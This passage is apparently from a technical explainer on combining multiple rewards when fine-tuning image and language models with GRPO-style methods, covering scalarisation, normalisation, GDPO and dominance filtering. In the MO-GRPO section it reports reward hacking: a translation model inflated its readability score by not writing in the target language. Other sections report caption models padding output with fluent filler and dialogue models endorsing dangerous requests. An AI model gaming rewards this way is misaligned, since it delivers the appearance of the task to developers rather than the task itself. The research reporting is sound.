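The convexity argument also assumes that the mixture is among the available generators. An image generator is random because it starts from noise, but a network of limited capacity may be able to learn either of two behaviours but not how to switch cleanly between them. As a toy example, suppose a network has one adjustable setting $s$ between 0 and 1, and its average rewards are $s^2$ and $(1-s)^2$. Raising $s$ increases the first reward and lowers the second, so no setting dominates another. The weighted sum $ws^2+(1-w)(1-s)^2$ is a U-shaped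 curve, so its maximum is always at $s=0$ or $s=1$. No choice of weights makes an intermediate setting optimal, such as $s=0.5$, where both average rewards are 0.25.

Keeping two networks and choosing between them at random would restore convexity but would require storing both. It would not help the user who wants C, since each image would still come from one extreme or the other. Training can also fail to find the best weighted sum even when the front is convex, because gradient steps may lead to a local optimum.

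### Scalar does not mean linear

A different formula can choose C. If the reward is $\min(r_1,r_2)$, the lower of the two scores, C gets 0.4, while A and B get 0. This is still one number per image, so Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT could use it without changes.

The effect on training follows from the formula behind DPO, in which the best model multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the original model draws A, B and C equally often and $\beta=0.1$.

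| Reward | A | B | C | Images that fail one goal completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 84% |
| Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 79% | 11% | 11% | 89% |
| Lower of the two scores | 2% | 2% | 96% | 4% |

In their follow-up post, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a nonlinear scalar can solve the problem of unreachable compromises, but they list several drawbacks. Their example is an agent that collects rewards over many steps and must reach a threshold on one of those rewards. The nonlinear formula gives a result only when the episode ends, so the agent gets no feedback along the way, which slows learning. The agent also needs to know how much of each reward it has collected so far, because the best next action can depend on those amounts.

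For an image generator, using the minimum of the rewards instead of a weighted sum doesn't delay the reward or require keeping track of earlier ones, because the reward models score only the finished image.

Their distinction between the average of a nonlinear score and the nonlinear score of the averages also does apply here. Researchers call the first the expected scalarised return and the second the scalarised expected return, and the last two columns of the table of generators above show them in that order. "Always C" scores highest on the first and the even mixture scores highest on the second. Training on a fixed formula for each image can only optimise the expected scalarised return.

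A developer usually wants every picture to do well on all the qualities being judged, because correct boats in one picture do not make up for missing boats in another. When groups of users have opposed tastes, such as those who like vivid pictures and those who like muted ones, the developer needs different pictures to satisfy different groups.

It is possible to train on a function of averages, but the weights have to change along the way. If the aim is to maximise $F(J_1,\dots,J_M)$ for some smooth $F$, the chain rule gives the direction of improvement:

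$$\nabla F=\sum_m \frac{\partial F}{\partial J_m}\,\nabla J_m$$

Each update is therefore a weighted-sum update, with weights $\partial F/\partial J_m$ that depend on the current averages. With Nash welfare for two equal groups, $F=\log J_1+\log J_2$, and the weights are $1/J_1$ and $1/J_2$. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the second group counts four times as much as the first. The max-min algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues goes further and puts all the weight on whichever group is doing worst. The training code must keep the rewards separate to calculate these weights, even though every update uses a single number.

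The minimum also has drawbacks. It needs scores on a comparable scale. A raw ImageReward score is nearly always lower than a raw PickScore, so PickScore would have almost no influence. The minimum is also more sensitive to a single bad judgement. If one of four reward models scores a good image 0.4 too low, an equal-weight average falls by 0.1, but the minimum may fall by 0.4. And the minimum doesn't rise when any score but the lowest improves, so C ties with an image that scores (0.4, 0.9), although that image dominates it. Adding a small share of the sum, such as $0.01(r_1+r_2)$, breaks the tie in favour of the better image.

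### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation generalises the minimum by adding weights and a target. The developer picks an ideal score $z_m$ for each reward, at least as high as any image can achieve, and measures how far each image falls short. The image's penalty is its largest weighted shortfall:

$$T(x)=\max_m\ w_m\,\big(z_m-r_m(x)\big)$$

Training then uses $-T(x)$ as the scalar reward. With ideal scores of 1 and weights of 0.5 each, A and B both have a penalty of 0.5, while C has a penalty of 0.3 and ranks first. C wins whenever the weight on adherence is between 0.375 and 0.625. A wins above that range, and B wins below it.

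Unlike a weighted sum, this rule can put any Pareto-optimal image first, even when the Pareto front has dents. Suppose $x$ is such an image, its scores all lie below the ideal, and each weight is $w_m=1/(z_m-r_m(x))$. Then every weighted shortfall of $x$ equals 1. An image with a lower penalty would fall short by less than $x$ on every reward and so dominate $x$, which is impossible because $x$ is Pareto-optimal. Other images can still tie with $x$, as they can under the plain minimum.

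In a weighted sum, the weights set an exchange rate between rewards, so a large enough gain in aesthetics can always offset a given loss of adherence. In the Tchebycheff rule, the weights instead set the proportions in which the shortfalls should shrink, and a gain on one reward cannot offset an increase in the largest shortfall.

Only the largest shortfall counts, so the direction of training can change abruptly when a different reward becomes the worst. Golan and colleagues suspect this is why their Tchebycheff variant, which combined losses instead of image scores, collapsed to one reward at a time. A smoothed version replaces the maximum with $\mu\log\sum_m e^{w_m(z_m-r_m)/\mu}$. It gives every reward some influence and approaches the original rule as $\mu$ shrinks.

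### Goals that no fixed reward can express

Some theoretical results seem to rule out many ways of combining several goals into one scalar reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that rank policies by their averages $J_1,\dots,J_k$ on several Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They prove that if any scalar reward of this kind reproduces such a ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A scalar reward therefore can't rank policies by their lowest average unless the same reward has the lowest average for every policy. Apart from trivial cases, it also can't reproduce lexicographic rankings or rankings by how many averages reach a threshold.

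The result does not rule out the reward $\min(r_1,r_2)$, because that reward does not rank generators by their average scores. A generator that produces A half the time and B half the time has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), and so does a generator whose every image scores (0.5, 0.5). Under the minimum, the first generator's average reward is 0 and the second's is 0.5.

The distinction also weakens the objection about lexicographic goals. When a prompt asks for four giraffes, the GenEval counting reward moves in steps of 0.25. If the aesthetic reward runs from 0 to 1, the sum $r_{\text{count}}+0.2\,r_{\text{aesthetic}}$ ranks any image with a better count above any image with a worse one, and aesthetics only affects the order of images with equal counts. This works because the counting reward takes a limited number of values. The sum does not rank generators lexicographically, because their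 average counting rewards can differ by far less than 0.25.

Suppose a developer can compare any two random mixtures of outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a scalar utility can match all these comparisons, ranking each mixture by its average utility, if and only if the developer's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds a fifth condition, which is needed to split the utility into rewards for individual time steps. A generator that receives its whole reward at the end does not need this split, so the first four conditions are enough.

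Independence is the one that multi-objective goals tend to break. It requires that if someone prefers P to Q, they also prefer a mixture of P and R to the same mixture of Q and R. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can violate it. Suppose a developer wants the most attractive images possible, provided that average adherence is at least 0.5:

| Generator | Adherence | Aesthetics | Meets the constraint? |
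|---|---|---|---|
| Always P | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Always Q | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
| Half P, half R | 0.75 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Half Q, half R | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |

R is an image that scores (1, 0.5). The developer prefers P to Q, but prefers the mixture of Q and R to the mixture of P and R. No way of assigning each image a fixed reward gives averages that match both preferences.

This limit matters less if the developer needs only the best generator and not a correct ranking of all of them. If the developer can choose any policy, including randomized ones, the best generator that meets the constraint also has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights, although others may tie with it. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. They still require a correct full ranking because training rarely reaches the optimum, and a reward that ranks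 the other policies wrongly could lead training to a bad one.

Other limits come from scoring things one at a time. Abel and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that no Markov reward can express some tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task has one that can. One of its examples can easily be adapted to images. Suppose a user wants two posters in different colours, so red–blue and blue–red are both fine, but red–red and blue–blue are not. If a reward scores each poster separately and adds the results, the two good pairs have the same combined score as the two bad pairs, because each combined score counts every poster once in every colour. So if both good pairs have the highest possible score, both bad pairs must have it too.

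Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves this kind of problem with a vector of rewards and a threshold for each entry. For the posters, the first entry could be the number of red posters and the second could be minus that number. Requiring the first to be at least 1 and the second to be at least −1 allows exactly one red poster. Miura proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, a vector with thresholds can separate them from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. A single reward with a threshold can do so only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same average behaviour as a mixture of unacceptable ones.

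But a scalar reward also works if it scores both posters together, giving 1 to a pair with different colours and 0 to any other pair. Onoda and colleagues' objective likewise gives a single number to a whole set of images. In these cases the developer needs to score several images together, and using a vector is one way to avoid that.

### When the weights change later

Even a well-chosen scalar fixes the trade-off between goals at the time of training. Vamplew and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, since people's priorities differ and change. If the reward changes, an agent trained on the old one has to learn again from new examples, and it will perform poorly until it does.

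Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a version of this for generators trained with a drift penalty. He assumes that the model chooses from a finite set of outputs, that the later weights may differ from the training weights, and that the two sets favour different outputs. If the penalty is weak enough, the trained model does worse on average than an ideal system that is given the later weights and then picks the best output the original model could have produced.

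The three images show how large the loss can be. With weights of 0.6 for adherence and 0.4 for aesthetics, the trained model drew A 79% of the time. A user who cares mostly about looks might weight adherence at 0.1 and aesthetics at 0.9, which would make B worth 0.9, C 0.4 and A 0.1.

| Model | Average value to this user | Chance that eight images include B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, equal shares of A, B and C | 0.47 | 96% |
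| Trained with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.22 | 59% |

Training made the model worse for this user. It also made the obvious remedy, generating several images and picking the best, less reliable.

Gans's ideal system sets a high standard because it always finds the best available output. In practice, this requires generating extra images and using a scorer to choose among them. Gans also proves that training never makes the expected result worse when the objective stays fixed and the reward measures it accurately. A developer who knows the right weights and expects to keep them therefore loses nothing by fixing them in advance, and avoids generating many images for each request.

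Keeping the rewards in a vector during training does not by itself prevent the loss, because a model trained with late scalarisation and one fixed set of weights also ends up with one trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues propose learning good behaviour for many possible weights at once, so that a user can choose among them afterwards. They acknowledge that this generally takes more computation than training on a single scalar, and that the amount grows with the number of objectives.

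## How can adding rewards distort the training signal?

GRPO adds the rewards before normalising the total, and that order affects how much each reward counts. As a result, a developer who knows the right weights and never wants to change them can still train on different ones.

### Why the reward with the larger spread counts for more

Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes, and a developer gives equal weight to the GenEval counting reward and an aesthetic score. The model draws four images, with invented aesthetic scores:

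| Image | Counting reward | Aesthetic score | Advantage if GRPO sums first | Sum of separately normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four giraffes, plain | 1 | 0.55 | +0.78 | 0 |
| B: four giraffes, attractive | 1 | 0.65 | +1.18 | +2 |
| C: two giraffes, plain | 0.5 | 0.55 | −1.18 | −2 |
| D: two giraffes, attractive | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.78 | 0 |

For a prompt that specifies a number of giraffes, the counting rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25 within the group of images, while the aesthetic scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05. If GRPO adds the two rewards before normalizing the total, the correct number of giraffes therefore raises an image's advantage by 1.96, while a good aesthetic score raises it by only 0.39.

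Golan and colleagues prove the general rule. Let $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ be the mean and standard deviation of reward $m$ within the group, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the weighted sum. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\sigma_m$ gives

$$\hat A_i=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,(r_{m,i}-\mu_m)}{\sigma_R}=\sum_m \frac{w_m\sigma_m}{\sigma_R}\cdot\frac{r_{m,i}-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

The last fraction is how many standard deviations image $i$ lies above the group's average on reward $m$, and the factor in front of it is that reward's effective weight. For two rewards $m$ and $n$, the ratio of effective weights is $w_m\sigma_m/(w_n\sigma_n)$, which is 5 in the giraffe example although the developer intended 1. Because $\sigma_R$ cancels, the ratio stays the same whether the code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as the Flow-GRPO code does, or doesn't divide at all. The difference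 in standard deviations is also why the aesthetic score would have outweighed PickScore about twelvefold in Tamboli and colleagues' raw sum.

Summing first is correct if the developer wants half a point of counting to be worth exactly half a point of aesthetics, since an image loses more points for the missing giraffes, but it distorts the signal if the developer wants the two qualities to have equal influence. Equal influence makes more sense for learned reward models, whose scales are arbitrary.

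An ordinary weighted sum can also give the rewards equal influence if the developer divides each weight by that reward's typical spread. Matching the rewards' average scores is not enough because their spreads can still differ, as may have happened when Zheng and colleagues rescaled PickScore.

Conflict between rewards can make the problem worse. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between each reward and the advantage for a large group and equal weights:

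$$\text{Corr}(R_i,\hat A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_R\,\sigma_i}$$

If two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are added with equal weights, their correlations with the sum are 0.20 and 0.98. If the two rewards instead have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, the first reward's correlation with the sum drops to −0.33. Training then tends to favour outputs that score worse on the first reward, even though its weight is positive.

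### MO-GRPO and the translator that stopped translating

Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the normalised rewards with equal weights, as in the last column of the giraffe table. In the two cases above, each reward would have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage when the rewards are independent and 0.50 when they conflict. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the advantage.

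The MO-GRPO paper first compares its method with GRPO on a toy problem with 50 options and three noisy rewards. The rewards tracked nearly the same underlying value, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO learned all three rewards, while GRPO learned the two less noisy ones slowly or not at all. GRPO therefore gave the most influence to the reward that carried the least information.

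They then trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Llama 3.2, a small open model, found a loophole when they trained it with GRPO. It often raised its readability score by not writing in the target language at all. Ichihara and colleagues also tried patching the reward, adding a large penalty for text that was not Chinese. GPT-4o-mini judged the results for Chinese:

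| Training | Output not in Chinese | Win rate against untrained model | Output not in Chinese, patched reward | Win rate, patched reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | – | 14.7% | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Normalising each reward separately nearly stopped the model from exploiting the loophole, without anybody having to notice it. But once the researchers had patched the faulty readability reward, plain GRPO did almost as well as MO-GRPO had done without the patch. The fault was in the readability reward, and summing the rewards made it much more damaging.

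Ichihara and colleagues also tested a well-built weighted sum more directly, by normalising each reward with a mean and standard deviation estimated once, on older translation data, and kept fixed throughout training. The model trained this way did not exploit the readability reward either, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale for each reward matters more than normalising within every group, but they caution that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make learning with fixed values unstable.

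Giving rewards equal influence can also leave their scores almost unchanged when they conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions using a learned reward that tends to favour long answers and a second reward for keeping to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. With Qwen2.5, the learned reward went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length reward from 0.42 to 0.44, while GRPO raised the learned reward to 5.81 and lowered the length reward to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the original model as the right response to such a conflict, but a developer who cared more about the learned reward might prefer GRPO's result.

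### When different totals get the same advantage

The second distortion can occur even when the rewards have the same scale. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates it with two outputs and two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. The table shows the second output's advantage. The first output's advantage is the negative of this.

| Rewards of first output | Rewards of second output | Totals | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, rewards normalised separately |
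|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | +0.7071 | +0.7071 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | +0.7071 | +1.4142 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | +0.7071 | +0.7071 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

If two outputs have total rewards of 0 and 1, the second is 0.5 above the mean and the standard deviation is 0.7071 (the paper divides by one less than the number of outputs), so its advantage is 0.5/0.7071, or 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the second output's distance above the mean and the standard deviation both double, so its advantage stays the same. An output that wins on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that wins on a single reward. Normalising the rewards separately gives the output that wins on both an advantage of 0.7071 for each reward.

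The collapse comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, and it would also happen with a single reward that took the values 0, 1 and 2. Without that division, the advantages are ±0.5 and ±1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also keeps them different, so image training that uses the Flow-GRPO code should avoid the collapse, though unequal spreads remain a problem.

Separate normalisation does not recover every distinction either. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three outputs that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. GDPO gives these outputs non-zero advantages for each reward, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. Their statement that GDPO would give these outputs non-zero advantages is therefore true for each reward but does not hold for the equally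 weighted sum.

### The GDPO procedure

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. One update works as follows:

1. The model generates a group of outputs for each prompt, and every reward function scores every output.
2. For each reward separately, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. It multiplies these advantages by the developer's weights and adds them up for each output.
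4. It takes the sums for all the prompts in the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.
5. It uses the result in GRPO's usual clipped objective.

MO-GRPO has no equivalent of the fourth step, which keeps updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. Some GDPO runs failed to converge without that step.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on language models only. The first task was to call external software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs:

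| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO throughout, but the gap between them was much smaller than either method's improvement over the untrained model. Removing the division from GRPO would have preserved the difference between winning on one reward and winning on two, but without it the smaller model failed to learn the format at all. The division doesn't change the ratio of the rewards' effective weights, so unequal spreads alone cannot explain this failure. The size of the updates may have been the problem.

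The second task was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the results were:

| Model | Untrained: accuracy (over the limit) | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
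| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made the models far more concise, but the models lost less accuracy with GDPO. For the smallest model, GDPO was clearly more accurate than GRPO on three of the four easier benchmarks and led by half a point on the other. For the two larger models, the differences were under a point, with GDPO ahead in some cases and GRPO in others.

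In the third task, DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote code. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rates on four benchmarks were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within a point of each other, but GDPO had lower rates of overlong answers (by 2.7 to 4.1 points) and bugs (by 0.7 to 2.0 points).

### Easy rewards and conditioned rewards

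In the mathematics runs, where a short answer is easier to produce than a correct one, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness fell. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by no more than 1.3 points. The share clearly rose only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

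One remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. The easy reward then keeps its value if the hard reward reaches a chosen threshold, and drops to zero if it doesn't.

In the mathematics task, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The next table gives averages over all five mathematics benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model. The untrained model averaged 68.0% accuracy and went over the limit 54.2% of the time.

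| Length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Conditioned | 1 | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Conditioned | 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, GRPO with a lower weight on that reward matched the accuracy of GDPO with equal weights but exceeded the length limit more often. Both conditioning the reward and lowering its weight raised GRPO's accuracy from 68.3% to 70.6%, a bigger gain than switching to GDPO produced at any single setting, but also led to more long answers. GDPO still had the better trade-off between accuracy and length, and with the conditioned reward at full weight it beat GRPO on both measures.

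A conditioned reward works without GDPO or a vector, because the sum of the correctness reward and the conditioned length reward is a nonlinear scalar reward that plain GRPO can use. A developer of an image model could do the same by counting the aesthetic score only when a picture shows the right number of giraffes.

Normalising each reward separately can also change their relative weights in ways nobody chose. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which eight are correct and 15 are within the length limit. In a raw sum, being wrong and being too long each lower an answer's reward by one point. In this group, the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.52 and the length reward has one of 0.25. After separate normalisation, being wrong therefore lowers the reward by 1.9 and being too long lowers it by 4, about twice as much. This may partly explain why training with GDPO kept answers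 within the length limit so well.

### Image captions

Ban and colleagues use GDPO-style normalisation to train an image generator, but the more detailed evidence comes from models that take in pictures and produce text. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about pictures and found that GDPO raised accuracy by about 2% on average compared with GRPO.

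Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models at Apple to write image captions. They used three continuous rewards: precision (the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to), recall (how much of a reference caption it covers) and language quality. Exact ties between totals are rare with continuous rewards, but *BalCapRL* proves that adding the rewards still loses information. Suppose a caption with precision 0.8 and recall 0.4 is replaced by one with precision 0.5 and recall 0.7. The total is unchanged, and so are the mean and standard deviation of the group's totals, so GRPO gives the new caption the same advantage as the old one. Normalising each reward separately would generally give it a different advantage. The proof covers groups of three or more outputs in which every reward varies.

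This is less of a problem for weighted sums than it seems, because a developer who gives precision and recall equal weight has already decided that those two captions are equally good. Separate normalisation also creates ties. In the giraffe example, images A and D have different totals but the same advantage in the last column.

Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with equally weighted reward components and removed one component at a time. DCScore measures whether a caption is correct and complete. CaptionQA tests whether it contains enough information to answer questions about the picture, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

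| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Rewards summed before normalisation | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Precision without the pointing condition | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 |

Summing the rewards first made the model worse on all three measures than it was before training. The average length of its captions also fell from 131 to 96, perhaps because a caption with fewer claims has fewer mistakes. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to GRPO's difficulty in learning from several rewards that behave differently. They did not test a sum of rewards rescaled to have equal spreads, so unequal spreads could account for much of the decline.

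In the last row, dropping the requirement that a claim refer to something a person could point to did about as much harm as summing the rewards before normalising them, because the model filled its captions with fluent remarks about atmosphere and composition. Separate normalisation did not prevent the harm from a badly defined reward or remove the need to choose weights. For their main results, Ye and colleagues weighted precision a third as heavily as each of the other two rewards, which raised CapArena from −12.0 to −3.8 and lowered DCScore from 52.0 to 50.8.

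### Amplified noise

A small spread in scores sometimes means the outputs hardly differ. Suppose seven of eight images have an aesthetic score of 0.600 and the eighth has 0.601. Normalising each reward separately gives the eighth image an aesthetic advantage of +2.47 and each of the others −0.35, the same values as if the eighth had scored 0.9. In a raw sum, the 0.001 difference would have almost no effect.

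Chen and colleagues note that GDPO relies on a small constant in the denominator to stabilize a reward that barely varies. This works when all the scores are identical, but when the scores are noisy, the constant helps only if it is large compared with the noise.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*) ran into this problem when training a language model to talk with simulated dementia patients. Many of their rewards were tied at zero, and one unusual output could give all the tied ones a negative advantage. They replaced the normalised scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −1 to +1, with tied outputs sharing the middle rank of their block. In the example above, the eighth image would get +1 and the others −0.14. This limits the influence of a single outlier, although its advantage is still seven times as large as that of each tied image, and opposite in sign.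 Ranking doesn't help with noise when there are no ties, because eight scores that differed only by random thousandths would still get ranks from −1 to +1.

Dividing each reward by its spread over many prompts, as in Ichihara and colleagues' fixed-scale test, looks like the better compromise. It corrects a twelvefold mismatch in scale between reward models but leaves small differences within a group small.

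### One reward can still pay for another

GDPO adds its advantages together, so an output with +1 on each of three rewards and −2 on safety still totals +1, and training makes it more likely. Song and colleagues found that their models did something unsafe, such as endorsing a dangerous request, 11.5% of the time after GRPO and 7.6% after GDPO. A veto that gives any unsafe conversation a fixed negative advantage, whatever its other scores, cut GDPO's rate to 2.8%, while the average quality-of-care score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Their full method, which also uses ranks and rewards for individual turns of the conversation, reached 2.1% with a care score of 0.82.

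Within a group, GDPO still ranks outputs by a weighted sum of rewards, with each weight divided by that reward's spread in the group. It therefore never ranks an output above one that dominates it, meaning one that scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. But it also can't rank a compromise first if that compromise lies where the Pareto front curves inward. Because the spreads differ between prompts, the amount of one reward needed to offset a loss in another also differs.

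Golan and colleagues make a related criticism of MO-GRPO and GDPO. Both methods combine the advantages before the training update, whereas ParetoSlider clips each reward's advantage before combining them. In their example, an image has advantages of 2 and 0, the weights are equal and the clipping limit is 1. Averaging first gives the image an $r$ of 1 in the DiffusionNFT loss, the highest possible value, while clipping first gives it 0.75. But their own text-to-image runs set the limit at 5. In a group of 24 images, no normalised score can be more than about 4.8 from zero, so with those settings clipping never takes effect and both orders produce the same update.

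## Does selecting undominated images help?

GDPO and MO-GRPO keep the rewards separate only until they add up the advantages. Other methods use the reward vector earlier, to decide which images the model learns from. They compare each prompt's images on every reward and remove any image that another dominates. CaPO chose its training pairs similarly, but these methods do so during reinforcement learning, on images the model has just generated.

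Selecting undominated images is attractive because dominance requires no weights and doesn't change when a reward is rescaled. But the filter can add only so much, because a weighted sum with positive weights never ranks a dominated image first. The filter can only change how strongly the update raises or lowers each image's probability.

### Parrot

An early example is *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024), which trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four rewards. Three measured aesthetics, human preference and CLIP's match between text and image, and the fourth estimated how positive the emotions are that a picture evokes. For each prompt and each reward $k$, Parrot adds a marker for that reward to the prompt, draws a batch of images and finds the undominated set $\mathcal P$. The update is

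$$\nabla J=\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal P} r_k(x_i)\,\nabla\log p(x_i)$$

where $\nabla\log p(x_i)$ is the change to the model that makes image $x_i$ more likely. Images outside $\mathcal P$ have no effect. At generation time, the user can include the markers for all four rewards or only some of them. Golan and colleagues describe Parrot as settling on one fixed trade-off, although these markers allow some adjustment.

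Parrot also trains a language model to expand short prompts with extra detail. On 1,632 test prompts with 32 images each, the average scores were:

| Model | Prompt match | Aesthetics | Human preference | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| Equal-weight sum (DPOK) | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| Parrot, image model only | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.305 |
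| Parrot with prompt expansion | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.313 |

The weighted-sum model, trained with an older reinforcement-learning method called DPOK, hardly differs from the untrained one, so it doesn't show how well a weighted sum can work. The last row shows that expanding the prompts made the pictures prettier but less faithful to what the user typed.

In a more direct test on 1,000 pictures of animals, Parrot balanced aesthetics and prompt match better than a version trained without the selection step when the prompt included the markers for both. In a user study with 100 prompts and 20 raters per prompt, people chose Parrot's images most often on all four qualities, but the study didn't include the version without selection.

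### How Flow-Multi masks images

Lee and Choi (2026), in *Flow-Multi*, brought the idea to Flow-GRPO. They argue that collapsing several goals into one reward leads to gaming of the chosen metric, unstable updates and brittle generalisation. One round of their training works as follows:

1. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws four images for each of 48 prompts.
2. Four scorers rate every image: an aesthetic predictor, PickScore, CLIPScore and a GenEval-style check.
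3. Among the four images for each prompt, the algorithm removes any that another one dominates.
4. It averages each survivor's four scores with equal weights.
5. It subtracts the mean of these averages, taken over the survivors from all 48 prompts, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the survivor's advantage. Removed images get an advantage of zero.
6. It updates the model with GRPO's clipped objective and a drift penalty.

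Flow-Multi therefore still trains on a weighted sum and uses the vector only to select which images contribute to training. Lee and Choi don't describe rescaling the scores before averaging them, so a reward with a larger spread would have more influence.

The zero in the fifth step causes a problem that Parrot mostly avoids. Parrot multiplies by raw scores, which are normally positive, so zero is the lowest weight an image can get. Flow-Multi subtracts a mean first, which puts zero in the middle. Suppose a batch has one easy prompt and one hard one, with three images each and these invented averages:

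| Image | Average score | GRPO advantage within the prompt | Flow-Multi advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, undominated | 0.80 | +0.93 | +1.04 |
| Easy prompt, undominated | 0.78 | +0.46 | +0.92 |
| Easy prompt, dominated | 0.70 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Hard prompt, undominated | 0.50 | +1.22 | −0.69 |
| Hard prompt, undominated | 0.40 | 0 | −1.27 |
| Hard prompt, dominated | 0.30 | −1.22 | 0 |

For the hard prompt, Flow-Multi makes the two better images less likely and doesn't train on the worst one, so the worst one becomes more likely relative to them. Ordinary GRPO would do the opposite. If the algorithm used every image, pooling the mean across prompts would add only random noise, because the resulting updates would cancel out on average, but they don't cancel once the algorithm has removed the dominated images. How often this happens depends on how far apart the prompts' scores are,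 but prompts for one dog and for a purple dog left of four clocks could easily differ this much on the GenEval check.

### How many images the filter removes

For a given image, let $u_m$ be the share of the model's images that score lower on reward $m$. If the rewards are independent and have no ties, each $u_m$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Another random image beats this one on all $d$ rewards with probability $\prod_m(1-u_m)$. In a group of $K$ images, this one therefore survives with probability $\big(1-\prod_m(1-u_m)\big)^{K-1}$. Expanding the power and averaging over every $u_m$ gives the expected share of survivors:

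$$\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(-1)^j\binom{K-1}{j}\frac{1}{(j+1)^d}$$

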